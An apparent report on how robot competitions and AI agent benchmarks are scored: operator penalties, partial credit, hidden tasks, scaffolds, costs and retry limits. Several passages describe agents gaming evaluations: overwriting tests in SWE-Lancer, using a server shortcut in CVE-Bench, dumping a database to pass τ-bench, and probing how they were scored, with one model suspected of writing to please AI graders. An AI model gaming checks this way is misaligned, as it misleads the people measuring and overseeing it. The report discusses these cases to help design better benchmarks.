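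The penalty for an operator's help varied widely. For the same result, a robot with an operator's help scored half as many points as an autonomous one at euRathlon (if judges gave an autonomy point for each achievement), a quarter as many in RoboCup Rescue in 2003, and less than a tenth as many for a traverse in RoboCup Rescue in 2026.

A larger scoring advantage for autonomy did not necessarily produce more of it. Only two fully autonomous teams came to Padua in 2003, despite the fourfold reward. About 40 teams entered the autonomous category in Beijing, where using an operator added only 20% to a robot's time. Beijing's task of following a known road is much easier to automate than searching rubble, as robots did in Padua. Incentives probably have the most effect when autonomy already nearly works.

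### The Beijing half-marathons

The first humanoid robot half marathon in Beijing, on 19 April 2025, treated remote-controlled and autonomous robots equally. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon to Be Held in Beijing E-Town* (2025) lists a ten-minute penalty each time a team replaced its robot. Most robots were not fully autonomous, and people ran beside them and sometimes caught them when they stumbled, according to Marathon Handbook's *Humanoid Robots Join Human Runners in Historic Yizhuang Half-Marathon*. Six of the 20 teams finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

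For the second race, on 19 April 2026, the organisers ranked both kinds of robot together but multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. As Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) explains, a remote-controlled run of 60 minutes counted as 72. A remote-controlled robot with time *r* therefore beats an autonomous one with time *a* only if

1.2*r* < *a*, or *r* < 0.833*a*

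So remote control is worth choosing only if it shortens the run by more than a sixth. It did not come close to that among the fastest robots, all made by the Chinese phone company Honor:

| Robot | Control | Actual time | Time that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | Autonomous | 50:26 | 50:26 |
| Second | Autonomous | about 51 min | about 51 min |
| Third | Autonomous | about 53 min | about 53 min |
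| First across the line | Remote | 48:19 | 57:59 |

CGTN (2026) gives exact times for the winner and the remote-controlled robot, and Fortune (2026) gives approximate times for second and third place. The remote-controlled robot was 4% faster than the winner. To win under the rule, it would have had to finish in about 42 minutes. Any multiplier above about 1.04 would have put it behind the winner, so the organisers could have halved the surcharge without changing who won. A multiplier above about 1.10 would have put it behind all three autonomous robots.

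The multiplier clearly affected the ranking, but its effect on what teams built is less certain. Liang Liang of the Chinese Institute of Electronics said it was meant to encourage autonomous navigation (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing*, 2026). When registration closed, 38% of the teams were autonomous (Beijing Municipal Government, *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course*, 2026). ANTARA (2026) presents this share as a result of the rule.

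The timing fits, and the rule gave teams a good reason to choose autonomy. But Liang described the organisers' purpose rather than any team's reasons, and much else changed between the two races. The number of teams grew about fivefold. ANTARA also reports that many teams now used one of a few standard robots, which let them concentrate on software. The Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced shared robots, affordable computing and help with mapping the course. It also promised the winners industrial orders worth more than 1 million yuan, whereas first prize in 2025 was 5,000 yuan.

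The multiplier explains little of the improvement in speed. The winning time fell by 69%, but the remote-controlled robot was slightly faster than the autonomous winner. Better robots and running software must explain most of the change for both kinds of robot.

Li (2026) reports that the rules allowed human intervention in four situations, even for robots counted as autonomous. Teams also knew the route and could get help mapping it, so the race tested whether a robot could quickly follow a prepared road with slopes and sharp turns, not whether it could navigate an unfamiliar city.

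The multiplier also doesn't account for the chance of finishing. Suppose a robot is equally fast under either kind of control but finishes 90% of the time with an operator and 60% without one. A team should then choose autonomy if it wants to win, but an operator if it mainly wants to finish. A fixed penalty, meanwhile, gets harsher as robots improve. The ten-minute penalty for replacing a robot was 6% of the winning time in 2025 but would have been 20% in 2026.

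### Judges at the controls

The Avatar XPRIZE tested whether someone from outside the team could operate the robot, rather than trying to reduce the operator's role. In the final, a judge had 45 to 60 minutes to learn a system and then controlled the robot from another room while the team could only watch.

The final had ten tasks, worth one point each, in a fixed order. They included reporting to a mission commander, finding the heavier canister among several by lifting them, unscrewing a bolt with a drill and picking out a rough rock by touch. If the robot failed at one task, the run ended. Judges gave up to five more points for how present the operator seemed and felt, how well the two sides could see and hear each other, and how easy the system was to use.

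NimbRo, from the University of Bonn, won with all 15 points in 5 minutes and 50 seconds. Pollen Robotics, a French company, also got 15 points but took five minutes longer. Four of the 17 teams completed the course. Hauser and colleagues estimate that someone doing the tasks in person would have needed one or two minutes.

The rule seems to have made teams work on interfaces and training, although judges thought many teams still neglected them. NimbRo's operators moved copies of the robot's arms, so they didn't have to learn how their movements corresponded to the robot's. The display switched to a rear camera when the robot backed up and included a cheat sheet for the tasks. Team Northeastern, which came third, put a microphone near the robot's hand so the operator could hear it scratch the rough rock. These designs fit the rule better than designs for expert operators would have, but NimbRo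 also had contest experience and advanced equipment.

The rule gave teams less reason to let software do part of the work. Only four finalists reported any assistance for the operator beyond what the robot needed to function, such as keeping its arms away from obstacles. Hauser and colleagues think the contest's scope probably discouraged such work. A judge with an hour of training may well find a robot easier to control if it copies the judge's every movement.

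The operators were judges who had technical knowledge and were not prone to sickness from virtual reality. The organisers chose those with the most experience from the semifinals and assigned two to each team, keeping average skill about equal across teams. Balancing skill made the comparison fairer, but the scores measure how well the systems worked for practised judges, not for a nurse or firefighter using one for the first time.

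Changes in scoring and requirements between the semifinals and the final greatly affected the ranking. Judges' impressions accounted for about two-thirds of the points in the semifinals and a third in the final. The final also required longer journeys, finer handling and a wireless connection. Pollen Robotics rose from 12th to second, while iCub, an Italian team with a walking robot, fell from second to 14th after its robot hit something and broke down. Several teams built special hardware or software for the drill and the rock, which they might not have needed for the semifinal's puzzle, business meeting and museum visit. Network trouble also affected the results, particularly for teams such as iCub that had done their semifinal tests at home.

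### Whole tasks or single steps

In the first two years of RoboCup@Home, a robot earned points for a test only if it completed the whole task. In 2008 the organisers divided each test into steps and awarded points for each one. The share of test attempts that scored nothing fell from 83% in 2006 to 64% in 2007 and 41% in 2008.

The last fall in the share of zero scores is weak evidence that partial scoring improved the robots. The share had already dropped by 19 percentage points before the change, and giving points for single steps makes a zero less likely even if the robots don't improve. Partial scoring more clearly helped show which abilities were weak. In 2008 the best result for following a person was 100% of the available points, while the best for handling objects was 3%. An all-or-nothing score for fetching a drink would have combined the two abilities and hidden that difference.

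Partial credit can still hide abilities if the steps have a fixed order. Suppose a test has five equal steps and a robot has an 80% chance at each:

| Scoring rule | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| All or nothing | 33% |
| Points for each step, but a failure ends the test | 54% |
| Points for each step, and the robot can go on after a failure | 80% |

From 2008, RoboCup@Home used the middle rule. A test typically began with the robot noticing that a door had opened and then understanding a command. A loose cable or a noisy hall could end the attempt there, before a robot that was good at handling objects had touched one. The Avatar XPRIZE final had the same problem, because a robot that failed the drill task never reached the rock task. Hauser and colleagues recommend adding up points across separate tasks, as in a decathlon.

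In 2015 the RoboCup@Home organisers replaced many first-stage tests with short tests of separate abilities. Each team did each test three times and was scored on the average of its best two runs. The organisers also let robots get help with a step or skip it. Scores rose in 2016, and Matamoros and colleagues credit the new tests with showing teams their weaknesses. But teams also began to chase easy points, and they did worse in tests that combined several abilities. Scores fell to their lowest level in 2017, when the organisers made the tasks harder and several experienced teams moved to new leagues with standard robots.

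Which approach is better depends on the purpose. An all-or-nothing score is closer to what matters to a household user, who needs the robot to deliver the drink. But when most robots fail, such a score gives developers and organisers hardly any information.

### Did success carry over to the field?

The driving contests have the strongest claim to practical influence. Stanford and Carnegie Mellon took the first two places in both 2005 and 2007, and Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 with leading members of both teams, including Sebastian Thrun and Chris Urmson. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. That was 13 years after the 2007 contest, and the work took far more money than the prizes had offered.

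A team's rank was a less reliable guide to later success than this suggests. David Hall's vehicle finished neither desert race, but he developed a rotating laser scanner for the contest. His company, Velodyne, then sold scanners to other teams, and five of the six vehicles that finished the Urban Challenge carried one. Conversely, Bryan Salesky led software development for the winning car in 2007 and later co-founded the self-driving company Argo AI, which closed in 2022.

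Disaster robots have a more mixed record. Researchers who had competed in RoboCup Rescue developed Quince, a tracked Japanese robot with flippers. From June 2011 it entered the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima, where it climbed stairs to measure radiation and take pictures. This is good evidence that the skills the contest tested were useful. But the first robots inside were American PackBots, which the military had already used for years, so contest experience was not a requirement.

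On its first mission, Quince could not reach a basement because a stair landing was too narrow. Its operators controlled it through a cable because radio did not work well enough behind thick concrete, and in October 2011 the cable failed and stranded the robot on an upper floor. NIST had hoped in 2003 that radio interference would lead teams to handle cables better, so the contest addressed the right problem, though Quince's builders had not fully solved it.

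SCHAFT won the Robotics Challenge Trials, but its owner, Alphabet, closed the company in 2018 before it had brought a robot to market.

Several Subterranean Challenge teams had links to commercial products, but some of the companies existed before the contest. ANYbotics, which makes the walking robots CERBERUS used, was founded in 2016, two years before the contest began. Emesent, CSIRO Data61's partner, was founded in 2018 to sell drone-based mapping for mines. The contest gave both companies a demanding test and publicity, but they would probably have sold their products without it. Ali Agha, who led CoSTAR, later founded Field AI, which develops autonomy software for robots. CoSTAR came fifth in the Final, so a low rank evidently did not prevent commercial success.

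These examples are a biased sample because successful companies are easy to trace to a contest, while most entrants never built a product and get little attention. Strong laboratories are also more likely both to win contests and to start companies. A fair test would follow every team, including those that dropped out, and compare them with similar laboratories that never entered.

Contest scores also leave out much of what decides whether anyone uses a robot. When Memmesheimer and colleagues evaluated their cleaning and library robots, they considered safety, economic viability and how well the robots interacted with people, as well as the task. A mine owner would have to limit what they spend on a robot, but DARPA set no cost limit for robots in the Subterranean Challenge.

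## Designing competitions and benchmarks for AI agents

Tests for AI agents resemble robot contests. An agent gets tools and a task, such as fixing a program or changing a customer's flight. It takes a series of steps, and then a scoring program, or sometimes another AI model, judges the result. The people who design these tests face most of the decisions that DARPA and NIST faced, starting with what a passing score should mean.

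### What a pass stands for

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, divide the validity of an agent benchmark into two parts. A benchmark has task validity if every agent with the capability being tested can complete its tasks and no other agent can. It has outcome validity if its scoring program reports success exactly when the agent has completed the task. The researchers turned these ideas into a checklist and applied it to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

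In τ-bench, for example, an agent serves airline or shop customers. The designers deliberately made 38% of the airline tasks impossible, for instance by having a customer ask to change a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the scoring program checks that the booking records have not changed. But an agent that does nothing also passes these tasks, so it scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

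Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of several other flaws:

| Benchmark | What agents do | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Add features to software | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the size or layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench | Attack web applications | The scorer looks for a command in the log, not for proof that it ran | 32.5 points too high |
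| OSWorld, browser section | Operate websites | 13 of 46 tasks broke when the websites changed | 28 points too low for one agent |

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent without the password could still overwrite the files with a test that always passes. The team with the foam cubes at the IROS grasping challenge exploited a similar weakness.

Some of these figures are scores that a deliberately useless agent could get, so they don't show that developers exploited the flaws. But weak scoring has also affected real rankings. In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair reported bugs, and tests check whether each repair works. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found wrong repairs could pass, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

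Designers can catch many such flaws with little effort. They can run an agent that does nothing, write a program that solves each task to prove it is solvable, and investigate odd results in trial runs. In CVE-Bench, the researchers became suspicious when agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack, and found that the agents could reach the target server through a shortcut. Closing it lowered the agents' success rates by 10%.

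Even a sound scoring program measures only what its tasks require. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This judgement rests on users' impressions rather than a controlled test. If it is right, a benchmark of hard, precisely stated problems would give an office very little warning of this weakness.

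### Hidden and varied tasks

NIST can publish the cutting lists for its test lanes because a robot programmed with a lane's layout still has to climb the rails. An AI agent, by contrast, may be able to pass a test from memory if the task and its answer end up in its model's training data. Designers of agent tests therefore have more reason than robot contest organisers to keep tasks secret. A leak is also harder to undo, because it can affect every model trained afterwards.

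ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI, keeps several sets of tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the foundation reports the best scores only for tasks it has not published. The foundation also had members of the public try the puzzles in its ARC-AGI-2 test, and at least two people without training solved each one, so none of the tasks is impossible. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24% on the private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best score of 91.25% a year later. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the rise, because the tasks stayed private.

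Public practice tasks can mislead the teams that rely on them. An entrant in the foundation's 2026 contest found the public games a poor guide to the leaderboard, according to ARC Prize. A contest for industrial maintenance agents in late 2025 gives more detailed evidence. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, describe how it worked:

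1. Every team used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, and the same four specialised agents, which handled jobs such as reading sensor data and writing work orders.
2. In the planning track, teams could change only the prompts and code that produced a plan. In the execution track, they could change only the code that carried it out.
3. Teams developed their entries on 11 scenarios with a public leaderboard.
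4. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios, which involved kinds of equipment the teams had not seen.

In planning, teams that did well in the public evaluation also tended to do well on the hidden scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.69), although the average score fell by 11 points. In execution, the correlation was −0.13. The team that led the public evaluation fell from 73% to 45% on the hidden scenarios, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%.

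Patel and colleagues conclude that the public execution scores did not predict hidden performance at all. That is a little too strong, because with only 13 teams and 11 scenarios per phase, luck could easily hide a moderate relationship. But the public leaderboard was clearly not a reliable guide to hidden performance, and the final formula still gave public results twice the weight of hidden ones. Reversing those weights would have made more sense.

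Tasks can also change unintentionally. OSWorld's browser tasks broke because they used live websites, so Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's test environment at release. This keeps scores comparable over time, but also makes the test easier to memorize. A reasonable compromise would be to add new tasks within the frozen environment, much as NIST keeps a lane's design and changes its settings.

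### Eleven scenarios and twelve possible scores

The maintenance contest graded each of its 11 scenarios as a pass or a fail, so only 12 scores were possible. The best planning entries soon reached 72.73% (eight out of 11) and got no further. Twenty teams received only eight different scores.

An entry equivalent to the organisers' starter template passed eight of the 11 public scenarios, as did an entry with a prompt about 12 times as long. On the hidden scenarios, the entry with the longer prompt passed seven and the template passed six. Eleven scenarios were too few to show whether the extra work helped.

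The final ranking had the same problem. For each track, the organisers calculated

track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × match score

and then combined the tracks, with 40% of the weight on planning and 60% on execution. A team called Smart Maintenance Crew won with 57.00 points, ahead of WaterLevel with 56.78. One more hidden planning scenario would have given WaterLevel 0.4 × 0.3 × 9.09 = 1.09 points, nearly five times the gap.

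The formula also contained a mistake. The public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, but the match score, which compared meanings, ran from 0 to 1. It therefore added at most 0.05 points to a track score, although the organisers had given it a tenth of the weight. WaterLevel would have won if the match score had used the same scale as the others, or if both tracks had counted equally. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

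Partial credit would have separated the teams better. An AI judge already scored each scenario on six qualities, such as retrieving the right data, doing things in the right order and not making things up. The researchers recommend that future contests publish scores for separate skills. Such scores can overlap, though. Across the 22 scenarios, the rate of made-up content had a correlation of about −0.93 with overall quality, so these two measures provided nearly the same information.

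ARC Prize took its form of partial credit from robotics. Its ARC-AGI-3 test, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the goal and the rules. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, wrote in an online discussion copied by Qiksolve that the scoring formula was inspired by success weighted by path length (SPL), a measure used in robot navigation. Under SPL, a robot that reaches its destination scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path it took.

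ARC-AGI-3 scores a level by dividing the number of actions a person needed by the number the agent took, then squaring the result. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, where SPL would give it 50%. With ten times as many, it gets 1% instead of 10%. Chollet says the formula should discount brute force, which is sensible in a game where an agent could try everything. A forum critic, momom2, objects that the formula is informative mainly for agents close to human performance. That is a fair complaint about the early scores, since a total near zero could mean either that an agent solved nothing or that it solved several levels slowly.

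### What should a false claim cost?

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, an agent can earn points by giving every answer it can produce. Some τ-bench tasks ask for information and check only whether the correct text appears somewhere in the reply, so an agent that prints the entire database passes them. With the points it would also get from the impossible tasks, it would score 40% in the airline section. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, also ignored irrelevant text added to an answer, and its AI judge accepted empty replies where the correct answer was "N/A".

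DARPA limited this kind of behaviour with a cap on reports in the Subterranean Challenge and an accuracy multiplier in the AI Cyber Challenge. A fixed penalty is easier to reason about. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *w* points. An agent that is right with probability *p* gains on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*w*

so it should answer only if *p* is above *w*/(1 + *w*). With a penalty of 1 point, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 4 points, it should be more than 80% sure. A designer can set *w* by asking how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. For a list of possible suppliers, *w* might be close to zero. For a payment to a supplier's bank account, it should be much higher.

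An agent can also complete a task while causing damage, for instance by deleting other people's files. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend checking parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to touch. For impossible tasks, a benchmark could require the agent to state the rule that prevents it from helping, so that it cannot pass by giving no answer.

### Help that comes before the run

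People can do part of an AI agent's work without controlling it directly. They write its prompt, build its scaffold, decide when it should try again, and may correct its output before submitting it. A ban on help during the run doesn't prevent most of this, just as it didn't prevent Carnegie Mellon from editing its route.

The maintenance contest controlled some of this help by freezing most of the code. It also limited each team to 50 attempts, since a team that can retry without limit will eventually get a lucky score. But the platform kept its records by account, and 78 of the 149 registered teams listed more than one account. Because a retry limit works only if the organisers know which team made each attempt, they had to match accounts to teams by hand.

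The scaffold can matter more than the choice of model. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 7.8%, compared with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official scaffold caused the low score by discarding the model's reasoning after every action, so it had to start afresh each time. OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. The Decoder reports that, by OpenAI's account, these changes put GPT-5.6 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5.

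ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Claude Opus 5 could also improve with a different scaffold. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says its own scaffold raised the model's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. The company was advertising its product, but the claim shows why it makes little sense to compare one model's score on a special scaffold with another's on the standard one.

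When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. With the standard scaffold, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The adapted scaffold also kept its reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort (costs are rounded to the nearest $1,000):

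| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, adapted scaffold | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

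The next version showed a similar gap. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted scaffold and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

Both numbers are useful. The standard scaffold compares models through the same minimal interface. The adapted scaffold is closer to what a customer gets, because it relies on general features that OpenAI offers for any task. In that respect, it is more like Stanley's training on other roads than like an edited route. A scaffold with hints about particular games would be much closer to route editing.

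The standard scaffold also suits some models better than others. Astra scored lower with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%), perhaps because it kept losing the results of its earlier reasoning. With the adapted scaffold, the amount of reasoning made hardly any difference.

Models can also build part of the scaffold themselves. In another setup, GPT-6 Astra could run code, and it wrote one program to solve mazes and another to predict how guards would move. The model wrote these programs itself, but people taking the test had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

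ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports scores from both scaffolds and labels each one, but readers can still miss the distinction. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that both of Astra's scores came out on launch day, but OpenAI promoted the 99.9%. ARC Prize's summary table gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the scaffold. Scores should be labeled with their scaffold wherever they appear.

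### Three agents in an office

An example with invented numbers illustrates the effect of these choices. Suppose three agents, Ash, Birch and Cedar, enter a contest with 100 office tasks, such as reconciling an invoice or arranging a trip. An agent may submit several results for the same task and may ask a person for help.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 80 | 74 | 66 |
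| Results handed in | 200 | 90 | 80 |
| Minutes of human help | 180 | 240 | 20 |

Ash keeps handing in results until one is right. Birch asks a lot of questions, and Cedar mostly works alone and leaves a task unfinished if it gets stuck. Here is how they score under three rules:

| Scoring rule | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per completed task | 80 | 74 | 66 | Ash |
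| The same, but only the first 110 results count | 44 | 74 | 66 | Birch |
| 1 point per completed task, minus 1 for every 10 minutes of help | 62 | 50 | 64 | Cedar |

The cap lowers only Ash's score. If Ash's correct results are spread evenly, 44 of its first 110 results are correct. In a real contest, Ash's developers would respond by making it more selective, which is the purpose of a cap. The charge for help takes 24 points from Birch, 18 from Ash and only 2 from Cedar.

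Some penalties for help are easier to defend than others, though none of these rankings is the true one. Losing a point for ten minutes of help makes sense if a person could do a whole task in ten minutes. If a task would take a person half an hour, the same reasoning gives a penalty of one point per 30 minutes. The scores are then 74, 66 and 65.3, and Ash is back in first place.

It may be better to avoid points and count the time the agent saves. Suppose somebody also needs five minutes to check each result. The minutes saved are then

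completed tasks × *t* − minutes of help − 5 × results handed in

where *t* is the time a person would need for one task. If each task takes an hour, Birch saves about 62 hours, Ash 60 and Cedar 59. If each takes ten minutes, Cedar saves four hours and Birch less than one, while Ash wastes more than six hours of other people's time.

### When an agent should ask

An assistant that works alongside people needs to know when to ask for help, and on hour-long tasks the agent that asks for the most help is also the most useful. A contest that heavily penalized requests for help would steer buyers away from that agent and lead developers to train agents that guess instead of asking.

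One recent result illustrates the conflict. On GDPx, a test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, about four times the previous best. The research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Mowshowitz, explains that much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. A rule that charged for every human response would have penalised part of this behaviour. (Mowshowitz doubts that such metrics measure alignment well.)

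If a contest allows unlimited help without penalty, the person helping may end up doing the work, and the score will then be a poor measure of the agent. A contest can avoid this by standardising help instead of penalising it. Every agent could get the same helper, who knows the same facts and answers only what the agent asks. τ-bench does something like this with simulated customers, and the ANA Avatar XPRIZE did it with its judges.

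The score should also depend on what the agent asks for. An agent should probably lose no points for requesting permission to send a payment or asking for a fact that only the user knows. When a person has to correct a mistake or finish the task, the agent has failed at part of it, and the score should reflect that. For a product meant to run unattended overnight, a strict penalty for requests or a ban on them is fair, because nobody will be there to answer.

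### Budgets for money, time and attempts

Agents can often improve their results by spending more, so a score is hard to interpret without its cost. ARC Prize strictly limits the computing that its contest entries can use, and its leaderboard plots each model's score against its cost per task. The best entry in its 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task.

Higher reasoning effort doesn't always cost more or improve results. With the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored highest at maximum effort, and that run was also the cheapest of the six, presumably because the model figured out the games sooner and wasted fewer moves. However, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most of the cases tested. Those tests covered earlier models and different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but designers can't assume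 that the highest setting gives a model its best score.

Time also matters, and a plain success rate doesn't measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75 minutes. The scores differ by only about seven points, but if each agent works through tasks one after another, Astra successfully completes about 1.1 an hour and Sol about 0.5. An office with a long queue of tasks would care more about that difference in speed than about the difference in scores.

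A limit on attempts can also measure something the designers did not intend. In the maintenance contest, 17.7% of attempts failed the platform's checks, for instance because of how the team had packaged its software, and these failures still counted towards the limit. Only 24 of the 149 registered teams scored above zero, and 11 appeared in the final ranking. Most of the ranked teams came from industry, and none was a team of master's or doctoral students. The contest probably rewarded experience with software deployment as well as ideas about agents. The organisers had provided local trial scenarios, but an uncounted format check before each attempt would have reduced the problem further.

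### Cheap runs, and some expensive ones

Repeated runs should be much easier with software agents than with robots, because there is no physical course to rebuild and the agents don't wear out. Kapoor and Stroebl tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 per run. They ran hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours.

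But the most demanding tests are no longer so cheap. The 12 results for GPT-6 Astra in the table above cost almost $360,000, nine times as much as the whole study by Kapoor and Stroebl. At those prices, designers have to choose between more runs and more tasks.

Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is, but they can't make up for a small set of tasks. Suppose one agent can do 70% of a certain kind of work and another can do 80%. On separate random sets of *n* pass-or-fail tasks, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is

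√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)/*n*)

With 11 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference between two agents' scores is 18 percentage points, so a real ten-point difference would often disappear or even reverse in the results. That difference reaches two standard deviations only with about 148 tasks. Giving both agents the same tasks usually helps, because neither can draw an easier set. But running 11 tasks ten times is a weaker test than running 110 different tasks, because an agent that happens to be good at those 11 will score well every time.

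Designers should also fix the settings before the test. Picking the best result afterwards inflates a score, just as counting only a robot's best run does. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave GPT-6 Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and that the published version gave 99.99%. OpenAI said such adjustments are normal. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% at maximum effort and the best result, 99.9%, at a lower setting, so OpenAI may have switched to the best one. The difference is trivial here, but with the standard scaffold, the choice of setting could move the score from 17.5% to 62.7%.

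### Reading what the agents did

Unlike a competition robot, an AI agent may try to find out how it is being scored. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a security evaluation had tried to do so. Benchmark designers therefore have to keep the answers and the scoring program out of the agent's reach, and somebody should check the agent's actions as well as its submission.

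*Automating ML for Science* (2026) studies agents that try to improve published machine-learning methods. A trial on unprepared software exposed shortcuts, so the researchers closed them and separated the agent from the hidden test data. A different agent calculates the final score with a standard program, and an auditing agent reads the record of every run for signs of gaming. The researchers compared the auditor's verdicts with human judgement before relying on them. They also report how much results vary between runs, but they don't compare the agents with human researchers.

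Transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, can also explain honest failures. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did, such as rotating an object, but misunderstood how the whole game worked. An evaluator who had only the score couldn't distinguish this from a failure to see the object.

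In the maintenance contest, code and logs showed that the best execution entries mostly added safeguards, such as catching an error and continuing with partial results, and did not use new agent designs. Safeguards are valuable in a factory, but someone who saw only the leaderboard might have credited the winners with better reasoning.

The logs that Kapoor and Stroebl published contain 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is too much for people to read. AI auditors can read that much, but they can be fooled, and Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is particularly good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly. A sensible approach is to have an AI auditor read every run, and have people check everything it flags and a random sample of the rest.

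The adapted scaffold raises GPT-6 Astra's score by preserving the model's reasoning between steps, but it also makes runs harder to check in one respect, because OpenAI hides that reasoning from ARC Prize. With the standard scaffold, the model has to write anything it will need later in notes that anyone checking the run can read.
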